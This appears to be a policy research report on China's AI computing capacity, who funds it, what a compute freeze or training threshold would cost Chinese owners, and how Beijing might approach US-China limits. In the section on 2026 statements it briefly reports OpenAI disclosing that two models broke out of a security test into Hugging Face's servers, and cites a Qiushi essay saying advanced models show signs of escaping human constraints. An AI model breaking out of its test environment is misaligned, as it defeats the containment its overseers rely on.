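The most precise figure, from CAICT, is that Chinese AI data centers offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8%. The count can't include every chip in the country, although 郭 treats 36.8% as the national rate. A chip available all year provides 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion hours is equivalent to about 434,000 chips. China's capacity in mid-2025 was about 790 EFLOPS, which would take 790,000 chips even if all were as fast as an H100, and most Chinese chips are slower.

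CAICT's figure thus seems to leave out at least 45% of the country's chips. If the missing chips are mainly in the private clusters of big technology companies, the true national utilization rate is higher. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost none of the chips in the company's cloud were idle.

Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, puts average use below 30%, according to the Huxiu commentary. Zhang gets this figure by multiplying the chips' speed when working, about 60% of their rated speed, by their load, about 50% of capacity. Even a data center whose chips were always busy would score only 60% on this measure. It is therefore wrong to conclude, as the commentary does, that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power is wasted.

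Customers report higher use. In an April 2026 survey of 250 companies by CAICT and the research firm IDC, nearly half said they used between 51% and 70% of their AI computing resources. These companies have reasons to look efficient, and their answers would be weak evidence about a half-empty site in a remote county.

### The shortage of 2026

Chinese AI services processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, compared with about 100 billion at the start of 2024. Prices rose as capacity ran short. By September, the cloud divisions of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had all raised their computing prices, in some cases by more than 30%, Economic Daily reported. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions for its Kimi chatbot because its computing clusters were near capacity, according to Yicai.

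Some clusters are now nearly full. Huxiu reports that the leading platforms have utilization rates of 90% to 95%, and the operator of one cluster told Shanghai Securities News that almost all of it was in use. But only 60% of that cluster's customers were paying. The others were trying out Chinese servers, and some may leave when the trial ends.

These reports and the older ones may both be accurate, because an owner who has rented out every chip can call a site full even if Zhang's formula would put its utilization at 30%. Guo's figures for the biggest clusters show the same gap between space filled and computing done.

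| Type of site | Utilization | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | Over 70% of rack space filled, but servers only 25–40% used | High risk of losses in the first two or three years |
| Around 1,000 chips, leading projects | 60–85% | Very profitable |
| Around 1,000 chips, most state-owned and western projects | 25–45% | Long-term losses |
| Fewer than 500 chips | No figure given | Mostly losing money in a price war |

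Different measures explain only part of the contrast, because the busy sites also have better chips. Data centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are running near capacity and have sold their planned expansions in advance, while most of those with lesser-known brands are idle. Some high-end chips are so scarce that owners can value them at 70% of the original price after five years. Local state-owned platforms and smaller private operators have most of the idle capacity.

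Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI capacity but only about 11% of the demand, by 郭's estimate, while the east has 55.9% of the capacity and 74% of the demand. Hohhot and Zhongwei have attracted the biggest companies despite their western location, but they have had help from cheap power, good connections to Beijing or an early start.

An owner could make an old site useful by replacing its chips, but there aren't enough good chips. 赛格大道 writes that China's most advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for Chinese AI chips is at least 4.2 million. Cities are still building data centers despite the shortage. In July 2026, work began in Qingyang, Gansu, on a 5.1-billion-yuan center whose first phase will have 8,860 racks. Earlier that year, a company ran out of money and stopped all work at a computing center in Guangzhou.

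### Who would pay for a limit

Closing an idle data center would barely reduce the country's AI output, but its owner may still have debts. A center with 1,000 chips costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run and loses money if its utilization is below about 70%, according to Huxiu. If revenue rises in proportion to use, the same center at 30% utilization would take in about 13 million yuan and lose 17 million. A treaty that closed it would save the city money on power and maintenance, but the financing company would still have to repay the bank. The city could use the treaty as an excuse to ask Beijing for help with the loan, which it could not have repaid even if the center had stayed open.

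A freeze on computing capacity might even help a city that borrowed to build a data center whose chips are slow and idle. If the treaty counted the rated speed of all chips, the owner could scrap the idle ones, and a company with waiting customers could install the same capacity in faster chips elsewhere. The right to operate a given number of EFLOPS would then be worth money, and Beijing could let cities sell it to pay off their data center loans.

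The shortage makes any limit more restrictive for China. Under a freeze in mid-2025, Beijing could have met some new demand with idle chips. By late 2026, customers had taken most of the chips that developers want, so a freeze would leave much less room for growth.

China also has fewer idle chips to switch off than the low utilization rates suggest. The 2.4 billion unused chip-hours in CAICT's count are equivalent to about 274,000 chips sitting idle for a year. Even if each chip was as fast as an H100, they would add up to 274 EFLOPS, less than 11% of China's AI capacity in September 2026. If an equal ceiling required a deeper cut than that, Beijing would probably have to switch off chips that people were using.

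## How much of the money is public, and what a cap would cost

Public bodies will probably supply between a sixth and a half of the money China invests in computing power from 2026 to 2030. The range is wide because Beijing has not announced whether it will go ahead with a large data center plan funded mainly by government bonds. Most of the money is still unspent, so a freeze would mainly cancel future projects. Losses on existing data centers would be much smaller, unless a treaty made China switch off chips or stopped owners from replacing them.

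### The official totals

In July 2026, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) in new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This figure is a forecast, and nobody has budgeted the money. *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026), from the newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), reports that Jiang attributed the figure to unnamed "relevant institutions", which Xinhua's English report omits. Jiang was firmer about other infrastructure, saying China "plans to invest" more than 5 trillion yuan in the power grid and about 5 trillion in underground pipes, according to 刘 (2026), *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*.

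Two other totals cover the same five years. MIIT's plan for the communications industry includes 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure, and the draft data center plan that Reuters relayed in June would cost about 2 trillion yuan. According to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, the money for the data center plan would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital.

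| Amount in yuan | What it covers | Who would invest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion (NDRC) | New direct investment in computing networks, 2026–2030 | Mainly "enterprises" |
| 3.8 trillion (MIIT) | All information infrastructure, including phone networks, 2026–2030 | Telecom companies and larger internet companies |
| 2 trillion (draft plan) | A national network of data centers, over five years | Mainly the state, not counting what Alibaba and Tencent spend |
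| At least 5 trillion (draft plan) | The same network plus the power grid | Not reported |
| Over 7 trillion (NDRC) | All "six networks" and related fields, in 2026 alone | Not reported |

These figures can't be added together. A data center that China Mobile built in 2026 could appear in every row.

Oddly, the NDRC's figure for computing alone is higher than MIIT's for all information infrastructure. A footnote in MIIT's plan explains part of the difference. MIIT counts only telecom companies and larger internet companies, which leaves out the cities' financing companies and probably energy companies such as Envision. MIIT's figure also looks low. It is barely above the 3.7 trillion yuan the same companies invested from 2021 to 2025 and works out to 760 billion a year. At their pace in the first half of 2026, the three telecom companies would invest 235 billion a year, and Alibaba and Tencent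 would invest another 482 billion at their second-quarter pace. Those five companies would therefore nearly reach MIIT's annual figure, even without counting ByteDance or Baidu.

The 2 trillion yuan plan is probably part of the NDRC's 4 trillion, since the NDRC is drafting the plan and both figures are for the same national network. But Jiang did not mention the plan in July. If the plan is included, the rest of the 4 trillion would be mostly private money.

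### What counts as an enterprise

Jiang said that computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises and that this would leave enormous room for private investors. The Chinese word for enterprise includes state-owned companies. The state broadcaster CCTV's (央视) report on the 4 trillion, *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026), describes the investors as enterprises and lists the state-owned China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom ahead of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A company owned by a city government would count too. Enterprises could therefore pay for the whole network while the state owned most of it.

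The company that invests may have received the money from someone else. If the finance ministry sold bonds and passed the proceeds to China Mobile's parent as new capital, China Mobile would be the investor but the central government would owe the debt. This would reconcile Bloomberg's report of a bond-funded plan with the NDRC's description of investment by enterprises. Alternatively, officials may have scaled back the bond funding between June and July.

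### Whether government bonds could pay for it

The Ministry of Finance sells ultra-long special bonds, which run for 20 to 50 years, to raise money for particular purposes. It sold 1.3 trillion yuan of them in 2026, the same as in 2025 and up from 1 trillion in 2024, according to Yicai's *1.3万亿“国家长钱”到位* (2026). Of the 2026 money, 800 billion yuan went to major national projects, 250 billion to subsidies for people who traded in old cars and appliances or bought new electronics, 200 billion to equipment upgrades, and 50 billion to a package to raise domestic demand.

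If bonds covered the entire 2 trillion yuan plan, they would have to provide 400 billion yuan a year, half of the 800 billion that major projects received in 2026. There is little sign that computing received nearly that much. The 800 billion went to 1,417 projects in fields such as science and technology, the ecology of the Yangtze, transport, underground pipes, water and universities. Neither Yicai nor Economic Daily lists computing among the main fields. Some computing projects may come under science and technology, but officials would almost certainly have mentioned a field that took half the money.

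The existing state investment funds couldn't fill the gap, because most of the Big Fund's 687 billion yuan has gone to chipmakers and their suppliers. The plan would therefore need new funds, larger bond sales, or money that now goes to canals and universities. The finance ministry has moved in this direction. Its report on the first half of 2026 called for special bonds, local government bonds and central investment to focus more on "new quality productive forces", the official term for advanced industries.

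Long-term bonds are better suited to paying for canals than for chips, because canals last longer. If the government bought chips with a 30-year bond and the chips lasted five years, it would have to pay interest for 25 years after they wore out, with or without a treaty.

### What private companies spend

Shanghai Securities News reported that Alibaba's capital spending reached 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, up 75% from a year earlier, and Tencent's reached 52.8 billion, up 176%. Most of it was for AI infrastructure. The three state-owned telecom companies invested about 41 billion yuan in computing in the first half of the year, or roughly 20 billion a quarter. Alibaba and Tencent, which are private, therefore spent about six times as much as the telecom companies. The real ratio is probably a little lower, because the Alibaba and Tencent figures include some spending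 on other things and perhaps on data centers abroad.

ByteDance is unlisted and does not publish comparable figures, so the best available number combines it with five other companies. *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (China Banking News, 2025) cites an estimate from researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the three telecom companies would together invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, up from about 310 billion in 2024. China Mobile and China Telecom put about 43 billion yuan into computing in 2025, which is 9% of that estimate. If China Unicom spent as much as China Telecom, the state-owned share would be about 13%, close to the telecom companies' share of national AI capacity.

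Private spending has also grown faster than the companies planned. Alibaba said in 2025 that it would invest more than 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 32 billion a quarter, and it is now spending at twice that rate. If Alibaba and Tencent kept up their second-quarter pace for five years, they would spend 2.4 trillion yuan, or 60% of the NDRC's total. Their spending could easily slow, though, because export controls limit what they can buy, and a large delivery of chips can make spending much higher in one quarter than in the next.

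Smaller companies are investing too. In the first nine months of 2026, more than 70 companies listed on mainland exchanges disclosed computing investments, rental deals or large orders worth over 150 billion yuan in total. The total probably includes some money twice, since one company's order can be another's investment.

### A range for the public share

In the low estimate, Beijing drops the bond-funded plan and the telecom companies are the only large public investors. If China Mobile keeps to its 2026 budget of 37.8 billion yuan and then spends 100 billion a year through 2030, and the other two continue at their pace of early 2026, the three will invest about 690 billion yuan, or 17% of the 4 trillion. This estimate leaves out local governments, whose spending is hard to measure but appears to be much smaller, judging by the procurement documents that Reuters reviewed.

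The high estimate is that half the money is public. It assumes that Beijing carries out the whole 2 trillion yuan plan, that all the plan's money is public, and that the total stays at 4 trillion. This estimate is probably too high, because the plan would use some private capital, and if Alibaba and Tencent kept spending at their present rate, they and the plan alone would exceed the NDRC's total by 400 billion yuan.

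Until Beijing approves the plan, the low estimate fits the evidence better. Private shareholders in the telecom companies would bear some of the losses, which would reduce the state's own losses further.

### Where the banks come in

These shares exclude loans from state-owned banks. In September 2026, Bank of China and partners including the three telecom companies and the insurer PICC announced a program to finance computing. It will provide at least 300 billion yuan of "comprehensive" support to the industry by 2030, according to Shanghai Securities News. That is 7.5% of the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan, but the word "comprehensive" suggests that some of the support will be insurance or other services rather than loans.

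Broader lending figures are little help in estimating lending to data centers. China Banking News reported that at the end of 2024, Chinese banks had lent 3.27 trillion yuan to small and medium-sized technology companies, up 21.2% in a year. Lending to these companies grew 14 percentage points faster than other loans, but the companies work in every field of technology.

A bank loses money only after the borrower's own money is gone. Suppose a company with no other assets builds a data center for 1 billion yuan, 700 million of it borrowed. If a limit destroys 24% of the data center's value, the owner loses 240 million yuan and can still repay the bank. If the limit destroys 40%, the owner loses its entire 300 million and the bank loses up to 100 million. Both losses are part of the same 400 million fall in the data center's value, so adding the bank's loan to the value of the data center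 would count the same money twice.

China Mobile borrows very little, and the state would probably rescue any of the telecom companies rather than let it default. The banks' risk comes mainly from loans to smaller data center companies and to the cities' indebted financing companies.

### How to calculate a loss

When a company buys a machine that will last five years, its accountants usually subtract a fifth of the price from its profits each year. The part they have not yet subtracted is the undepreciated value. A limit's effect on assets that already exist is then roughly:

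**Loss on existing assets = undepreciated value × share made unusable**

Suppose a city spent 100 million yuan on chips two years ago. If the chips last five years, their undepreciated value is 60 million. If a treaty makes 40% of them unusable, the city loses 24 million yuan.

The formula is only as accurate as the accounts it uses. High-end chips are so scarce in China that some could sell for more than their undepreciated value. The formula would understate the loss on those chips, and it overstates the loss on idle chips that nobody wants.

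Forgone investment doesn't belong in this formula, because a company that doesn't invest still has the money. If a freeze stops a company from spending 1 billion yuan on a new data center, it loses only the extra profit the data center would have made compared with the next best use of the money. If the data center would have returned 8% a year and the alternative returns 5%, the freeze costs the company 30 million yuan a year.

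MIIT doesn't seem to expect the new data centers to earn much. Under its plan, the industry's annual revenue grows by 300 billion yuan, from 3.8 trillion in 2025 to 4.1 trillion in 2030, while AI capacity grows sixfold. If 70% of the NDRC's 4 trillion went into equipment that lasted five years, depreciation alone would be 560 billion a year. MIIT may be too cautious, and some of the computing revenue will replace falling income from phone services. But on these numbers, China would give up little direct profit under a freeze.

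The loss to the wider economy could be larger. Shanghai Securities News cites an estimate that the 4 trillion yuan will generate 12 to 16 trillion yuan of output along the supply chain. Estimates like this usually count a chip twice, once when the chipmaker sells it and again as part of the finished server, and they leave out what the money would have produced if spent elsewhere.

Beijing could replace some of the lost investment. The Politburo launched the "six networks" partly to support growth, and the NDRC expected investment in them and related fields to exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026, CCTV reported in June. Computing's share of that would be about 11% if the 4 trillion were spread evenly over five years. Officials could move bond money from data centers to water pipes or the power grid, which no AI treaty would limit. They couldn't redirect Alibaba's money in the same way, so a freeze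 would be harder to offset where the investment was private.

### Three illustrations

The following cases are illustrations, not forecasts. They include only money spent from January 2026 on and rest on these assumptions:

- Companies spend the 4 trillion yuan evenly, at 800 billion a year, and all of it on new capacity.
- Chips and other equipment take 70% of the money and last five years. Buildings and power connections take 30% and last 20 years.
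- When a freeze begins, half of the building money is in unfinished sites that have no other use.

| Illustration | Already spent | Loss on existing assets | Forgone investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 2,592 EFLOPS (September 2026), replacement allowed | 0.6 trillion yuan | Up to 90 billion | 3.4 trillion |
| The same freeze, replacement banned | 0.6 trillion | About 160 billion | 3.9 trillion |
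| Freeze at the end of 2027, replacement allowed | 1.6 trillion | Up to 240 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| The same freeze, replacement banned | 1.6 trillion | About 420 billion | 2.9 trillion |
| Training threshold at the end of 2027 | 1.6 trillion | About 70 billion | About 120 billion |

A freeze in September 2026 would have left China far short of MIIT's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS. But chips already running would have stayed in use, so owners would have lost money only on unfinished buildings. They could still have used some of those buildings to house replacements for chips that wore out elsewhere.

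If a freeze begins at the end of 2027 instead of September 2026, owners will have spent another trillion yuan. If replacement is allowed, they would forgo a trillion yuan less in investment but lose 150 billion more on unfinished buildings. If the public share is between a sixth and a half, public bodies would lose between 40 and 120 billion yuan on existing assets. Beijing has coped with much larger losses, such as the fall of about 3.8 trillion yuan in local governments' annual income from land sales.

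Estimating the cost of the training threshold requires two further assumptions. Suppose that a fifth of the chips are in clusters used for training runs that the threshold would ban, and that owners can't find other customers for a quarter of these chips. The threshold would then make 5% of the assets unusable. The undepreciated value of all the assets would be about 1.35 trillion yuan by the end of 2027, so owners would lose about 70 billion. If they found no new customers for any of the affected chips, they would lose 270 billion, more than under the freeze. Customers would probably not be that hard to find, because Chinese companies are short of chips for inference. The loss would also be much smaller under the looser thresholds of Miotti and Aguirre.

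### Chips wear out before buildings

If a treaty froze computing power and banned replacing old chips, a country's capacity would gradually fall to zero. If chips last five years, the 1,590 EFLOPS that China had at the end of 2025 would all be gone by the end of 2030. If China were frozen at 2,592 EFLOPS, it would have only about 1,000 left by then, and none by the autumn of 2031.

Under a ban on replacement, owners would still get full use out of the chips they had bought, but their buildings would then stand empty with three-quarters of their expected life remaining. This adds 180 billion yuan to the loss in the 2027 case. The ban would also prevent about 540 billion yuan of spending on replacement chips by 2030, at the cost per EFLOPS that the NDRC's and MIIT's figures imply. Chipmakers would suffer most, because they would lose even the replacement sales that an ordinary freeze allows.

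Because chips have short lives, advance notice would also make a stricter limit much cheaper. Suppose an equal ceiling required China to switch off a quarter of what it had built since the start of 2026. If this happened without warning at the end of 2027, owners would lose about 340 billion yuan. If negotiators instead agreed to a freeze at that date and a cut two years later, the chips would be three years old on average and the loss would fall to about 210 billion yuan. Buildings would account for nearly half of that smaller loss, and some owners could use them for ordinary cloud servers. Owners could reduce the loss further by switching off their oldest chips first.

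### Who holds the stake

The rows in this table overlap. For example, the central government could give bond money to a telecom company, and a state bank could lend to a private firm. The amounts for the telecom companies and private firms use the low and high estimates of the public share.

| Holder | Money involved, 2026–2030 | Effect of a freeze | Effect of a training threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
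| Central budget | Up to 2 trillion yuan in bonds and state funds if the draft plan goes ahead, probably little so far | Could move unspent money to other networks, but would lose some tax and dividends | Small loss of tax and dividends |
| State banks | At least 300 billion in financing from Bank of China's program, no total for other banks | Bad loans on unfinished sites, mainly to smaller companies and cities | Bad loans to owners of training clusters that find no new customers |
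| Telecom companies | About 690 billion without the draft plan, more with it | Most expansion canceled, existing chips still earning | Small, since they can rent chips out for inference |
| Local governments | No reliable total, much of it debt | Lost growth and tax in cities such as Hohhot, perhaps some relief for owners of idle sites | Small, except where a site depends on developers |
| Private firms | About 2 to 3.3 trillion | Most of the forgone investment | The largest loss, because they train most of the big models |

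## What Beijing would want from a limit

Beijing might find the financial cost of a limit on compute fairly easy to accept, because at least half of the investment that a freeze would prevent in China is private, and owners would lose little on the chips they already run. But a freeze would also keep China far behind the United States, and Communist Party writers already complain that certain countries use security as an excuse to restrict technology.

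### How investment could harden Beijing's position

The argument that state investment hardens China's position on a limit has four steps: public bodies own computing assets, a limit would cost those owners money, the owners can influence policy, and their influence makes Chinese negotiators less willing to sign. If any step is wrong, the investment has little effect on China's position.

There is good evidence that public bodies own a lot, including data centers and shares in chip companies.

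No country has capped its compute, so what public owners would lose under a limit can only be estimated. Their interests would also differ, because a freeze that hurt chipmakers and telecom companies might help a city with an idle data center.

The evidence is thinnest on whether telecom executives influence China's position on an AI agreement. They know the officials who write the plans, but there is no sign that they have changed that position or tried to. No limit has yet come close enough to adoption to worry them.

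Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials to its only earlier talks with the US on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In 2026 trade negotiators took over most of the coordination, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. Shortly before the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who ran the NDRC until 2023. Trade negotiators spend much of their time weighing losses to particular industries, so chipmakers and telecom companies may be heard more easily now than in 2024. This is an inference from who attends the talks, and nobody has shown that it happens.

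China's behavior in Geneva doesn't fit the hardening argument very well. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Chinese diplomats complained about American export controls on AI chips. Those controls hurt private developers such as Alibaba and protect the chipmakers that the state partly owns, although separate controls on chipmaking equipment hurt the chipmakers too. A government concerned mainly with the value of its own shares would have had mixed feelings about the chip controls.

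### How ownership could make a limit easier

The Chinese state can weigh a state-owned telecom company's loss against the country's gains from an agreement, while a private owner weighs only its own loss. The state can also afford the loss, and the Party appoints the executives who would have to carry out a limit.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a prize essay by Charlie Andrade of the University of Kansas, makes a similar argument about AI developers. Andrade counts about two dozen frontier organizations in the United States and China, most of them closely tied to the state. By contrast, American trade officials had to deal with 50,000 exporters and failed to control them. If the two governments wanted outside auditors to check training runs above a compute threshold, they would need to talk to about twenty laboratories, "whose chief executives can be summoned by name".

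The small number of Chinese developers helps, but their ties to the state are looser than Andrade suggests. None of the six in the essay, which include Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, is state-owned.

State ownership makes a limit easier for Chinese leaders to carry out if they already want one, but it gives them no reason to want one. It may also make their promise less convincing abroad, because they could order companies to hide chips as well as switch them off.

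### What China said and agreed to in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Alarm about AI was growing in Silicon Valley, but Catherine Thorbecke's September column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), describes Beijing as dismissing "fearmongering" about rogue AI and worrying more that people will use the technology to tear society apart.

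At the White House on September 24, Xi sounded more open to restraint than Trump did. Xi spoke of a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean that he still opposed guardrails.

The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has made clear which incidents are serious enough to report. Lonergan (2026) compares the arrangements in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary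 steps to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The summit's arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions neither agreement. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20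 summit in Miami.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about advanced AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), a writer identified as Qing Yuan says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The writer adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

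None of these Chinese statements mentions a limit on computing power. The *Qiushi* essay describes developing countries as lacking compute. A companion article on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), sets out the proposals and calls for giving those countries more of it. The article does propose "red lines" that nobody may cross. It doesn't specify what they would forbid, so they could in principle include a cap on training.

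Its other proposals weigh against a cap. Under them, governments would leave industry room to experiment and let each country choose its own rules. They would build trust by starting with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. A cap on chips would be one of the most sensitive subjects.

Even a serious incident did not lead Party writers to suggest slowing AI development. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a commentary for *Qiushi*'s website, 钟言 (2026) called for faster governance and better guardrails, but explicitly rejected stopping AI development as the answer.

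Qing Yuan is more specific about export controls. The essay accuses "certain countries" of treating AI as a security weapon, splitting the global supply chain with repeated unilateral controls, and so destroying the trust that joint risk assessment would need. American controls already limit China's computing power without its agreement. If Washington proposed a freeze, Beijing could see it as a request to formally accept the same policy.

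China's AI capacity more than tripled between June 2025 and September 2026, which allows a rough check on the hardening argument. If investment made Beijing less cooperative, its statements should have become cooler over that period. Instead, it agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, and the Party's own journal warned of a threat to human survival. But these steps required Beijing to give up almost nothing, and alarming incidents may have made it more cooperative, masking the effect of its growing investment. The check therefore rules out only a hardening effect strong enough to stop the two governments from talking.

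### A freeze compared with an equal ceiling

Beijing may care more about its position relative to Washington than about the money. Comparing limits that would cost China the same but leave it in different positions is one way to separate the two motives.

This requires an estimate of American capacity, for which there is no official count like MIIT's. In May 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI clusters and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. The estimate is old and covers only a small part of the world's AI chips. If the ratio still held in September 2026, American capacity would have been about 13,000 EFLOPS:

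**2,592 EFLOPS × 5 = 12,960 EFLOPS**

The table uses that figure and compares each limit with MIIT's target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030. The ratios assume that each country builds up to its limit.

| Limit | Maximum for China | Maximum for the United States | US-to-China ratio | Share of China's 2030 target lost | American capacity switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at September 2026 levels | 2,592 | about 13,000 | 5 to 1 | 74% | None |
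| Equal ceiling at China's September 2026 level | 2,592 | 2,592 | 1 to 1 | 74% | About 10,400 (80%) |
| Equal ceiling at China's 2030 target | 9,800 | 9,800 | 1 to 1 | None | About 3,200 (24%) |
| Equal ceiling at the present American level | about 13,000 | about 13,000 | 1 to 1 | None | None |

The freeze and the lowest ceiling would harm Chinese investment equally, because both would stop China at 2,592 EFLOPS. If Beijing cared only about its money, it would have no preference between them. If it cared about its position relative to the United States, it would much prefer the ceiling, which would make the United States switch off four-fifths of its chips. It is hard to imagine Chinese leaders being indifferent to that, so they must care about position to some degree. But this is a hypothetical choice that Beijing has not had to make.

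An equal ceiling at 9,800 EFLOPS would suit China much better than a freeze. State-owned companies could build everything they have planned through 2030, and Chinese chipmakers could keep selling to them. The United States would have to start switching chips off immediately.

That conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio. The ceiling of 9,800 EFLOPS is about 3.8 times China's capacity of 2,592, so it would already bind the United States if American capacity is more than 3.8 times China's. If the true ratio is ten to one, American capacity is about 25,900 EFLOPS, and the United States would have to give up 62% of it.

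Another estimate also suggests that American capacity is above 9,800 EFLOPS. McGuire writes that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms, counting new chips rather than all those installed in each country. China added about 1,000 EFLOPS in the first nine months of the year. If Chinese-made chips supplied only a quarter of that, or 250 EFLOPS, American firms would have produced about 12,500 EFLOPS over the same period. American firms sell many of their chips abroad, but American data centers also had a large stock before 2026.

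Negotiators would have to settle which country a chip counts toward, because American companies own data centers abroad and Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia. If a ceiling applied only to chips on a country's own soil, an American company could move its excess chips to the Persian Gulf and keep using them. If it applied by the user's nationality, as the new US rule on remote access does, China's total would also include the chips its companies rent overseas.

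A freeze could leave China in a better position than continued growth would. If American capacity grew by 60% a year from 13,000 EFLOPS, it would reach about 95,000 by the end of 2030, nearly ten times China's target. Chinese leaders who expected that would do better with a freeze that held the American lead at five to one. They would reject a freeze if they expected China to catch up, and the recent growth in China's capacity gives some reason to expect that.

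The two governments could also agree on unequal limits that let China grow. If the United States stopped at 13,000 EFLOPS while China built up to 9,800, neither country would have to switch anything off, and the American lead would shrink from 5:1 to about 1.3:1. But unequal limits can be fragile. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted 60% of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States and Britain. After failing to win parity, it gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

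A training threshold would set the same limit for both countries and would cost Chinese public bodies little. Beijing should therefore prefer a threshold to a freeze, whether it cares more about money or about its position relative to the United States. But developers would keep the models they had already trained, so the United States would retain some of its lead, which McGuire put at about eight months in the spring of 2026.

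Public investment may affect how high a limit Beijing asks for more than whether it negotiates. A government that has published a target of 9,800 EFLOPS would find it awkward to accept a ceiling of 5,000, and every large project it approves makes a low ceiling harder to defend.

### Whether the two governments could agree

McGuire thinks that an effective agreement on AI safety is "unattainable" as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. In his view, Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists using AI, and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. It would see any limit on its AI as arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the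 Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis that frightened its leaders into compromise.

None of these reasons depends on who paid for the data centers, so if McGuire is right, China would resist a limit just as firmly even if private companies such as Alibaba owned all the country's chips.

McGuire argues for "maximum pressure", meaning that Washington should tighten export controls until its lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24, so that China comes to want limits on American AI. The forecast of nearly ten to one shows how this could work, since a country falling further behind has more to gain from stopping the race. Washington is already partly following his advice, as the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad closes one of the loopholes he complained about.

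Andrade's essay raises a good objection, based on the political scientist William Norris's idea that economic pressure works only when the demand is small enough for the other side to accept. No amount of pressure will make a state give up something it considers vital to its survival, and Beijing has treated technological self-sufficiency as a national goal since 2020. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American restrictions would only push companies to become more self-sufficient. If they are right, pressure would lead to more public investment in chips and give Beijing more to protect.

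In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) worried that pressure on China could backfire. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might cut corners on safety or move against Taiwan. They could also build a data center of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could. McGuire reasonably responds to this last point that a data center needs chips as well as electricity, and China still makes few of the best chips.

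Brundage and Werner thought a deal was possible if Washington reassured Beijing that it did not intend to undermine the Party's authority. Each side could check the other's compliance, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They wanted negotiations to start before China "fully mobilizes its industrial base" for AI. Much of that mobilization has since happened, and a 2 trillion yuan data center plan would take it further. By their reasoning, a deal should be harder to reach now than in April 2025.

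McGuire thinks any such agreement would be impossible to verify. Yet he expects China would comply if it were far enough behind, because superior American AI would help detect cheating. If better detection could make a future agreement enforceable, then verification is a technical problem that governments could start working on now.

The history of nuclear arms control only partly supports McGuire's argument. He points out that Washington and Moscow signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet Union was well behind in nuclear weapons. But neither agreement capped arsenals. Moscow refused when President Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers in 1964, and it accepted the SALT I freeze only in 1972, after catching up in missile launchers. Being far behind made the Soviet Union willing to set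 up a hotline and restrict testing, but not to lock in its inferiority. China's acceptance of an incident channel in 2026 fits that pattern. A training threshold has a better precedent than a freeze because it restricts an activity, as the test ban did.

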